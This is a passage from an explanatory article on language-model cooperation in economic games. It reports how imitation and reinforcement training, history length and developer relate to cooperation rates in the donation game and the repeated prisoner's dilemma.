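| Assurance | 87%, 87% | 81%, 75% | 85%, 76% |

Most of the fall had already happened by the end of imitation training, when no other agent's gain or loss could have affected a reward. This weakens the case that Zarov and colleagues' team reward was responsible, but does not settle the question, because their model had already been through imitation training when the tests began and its cooperation changed during reinforcement learning.

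The pretrained models were not necessarily kinder. In the donation game they cooperated 54 percent of the time, close to chance, whether the recipient gained 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times. Later training may have taught the models to take the payoffs into account, and in these games the payoffs often favor holding back.

Longer histories had a similar effect. Seeing forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in pretrained models, 8 points after imitation and 11 after the final stage. A longer record includes older betrayals, and trained models may be more inclined to act on them. Because every player was a copy of the same model, a small loss of trust could also compound.

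Larger commercial models differ far more from one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, but not a reliable one from one generation to the next. Over successive versions, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash models.

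The last of the ten rounds is the most informative, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. A player would behave this way if a partner's displeasure mattered to it only while that displeasure predicted a loss. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments. The payoffs match those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, so cooperating with a cooperator in the final round again makes sense only for a player that gives its partner's points more than two-thirds the weight of its own.

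Concern for the other player could explain this, but so could a habit of fairness learned from text, and Affonso allows that the Claude models may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. The difference also can't be traced to a particular reward structure, because the companies' training differs in many ways. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both use teams of agents, but Zhang found that their public descriptions do not disclose whether the companies train the agents to coordinate. A clearer test would be to train copies of one model alone, in teams and against opponents, with equal computation, and then have them all play the final round.
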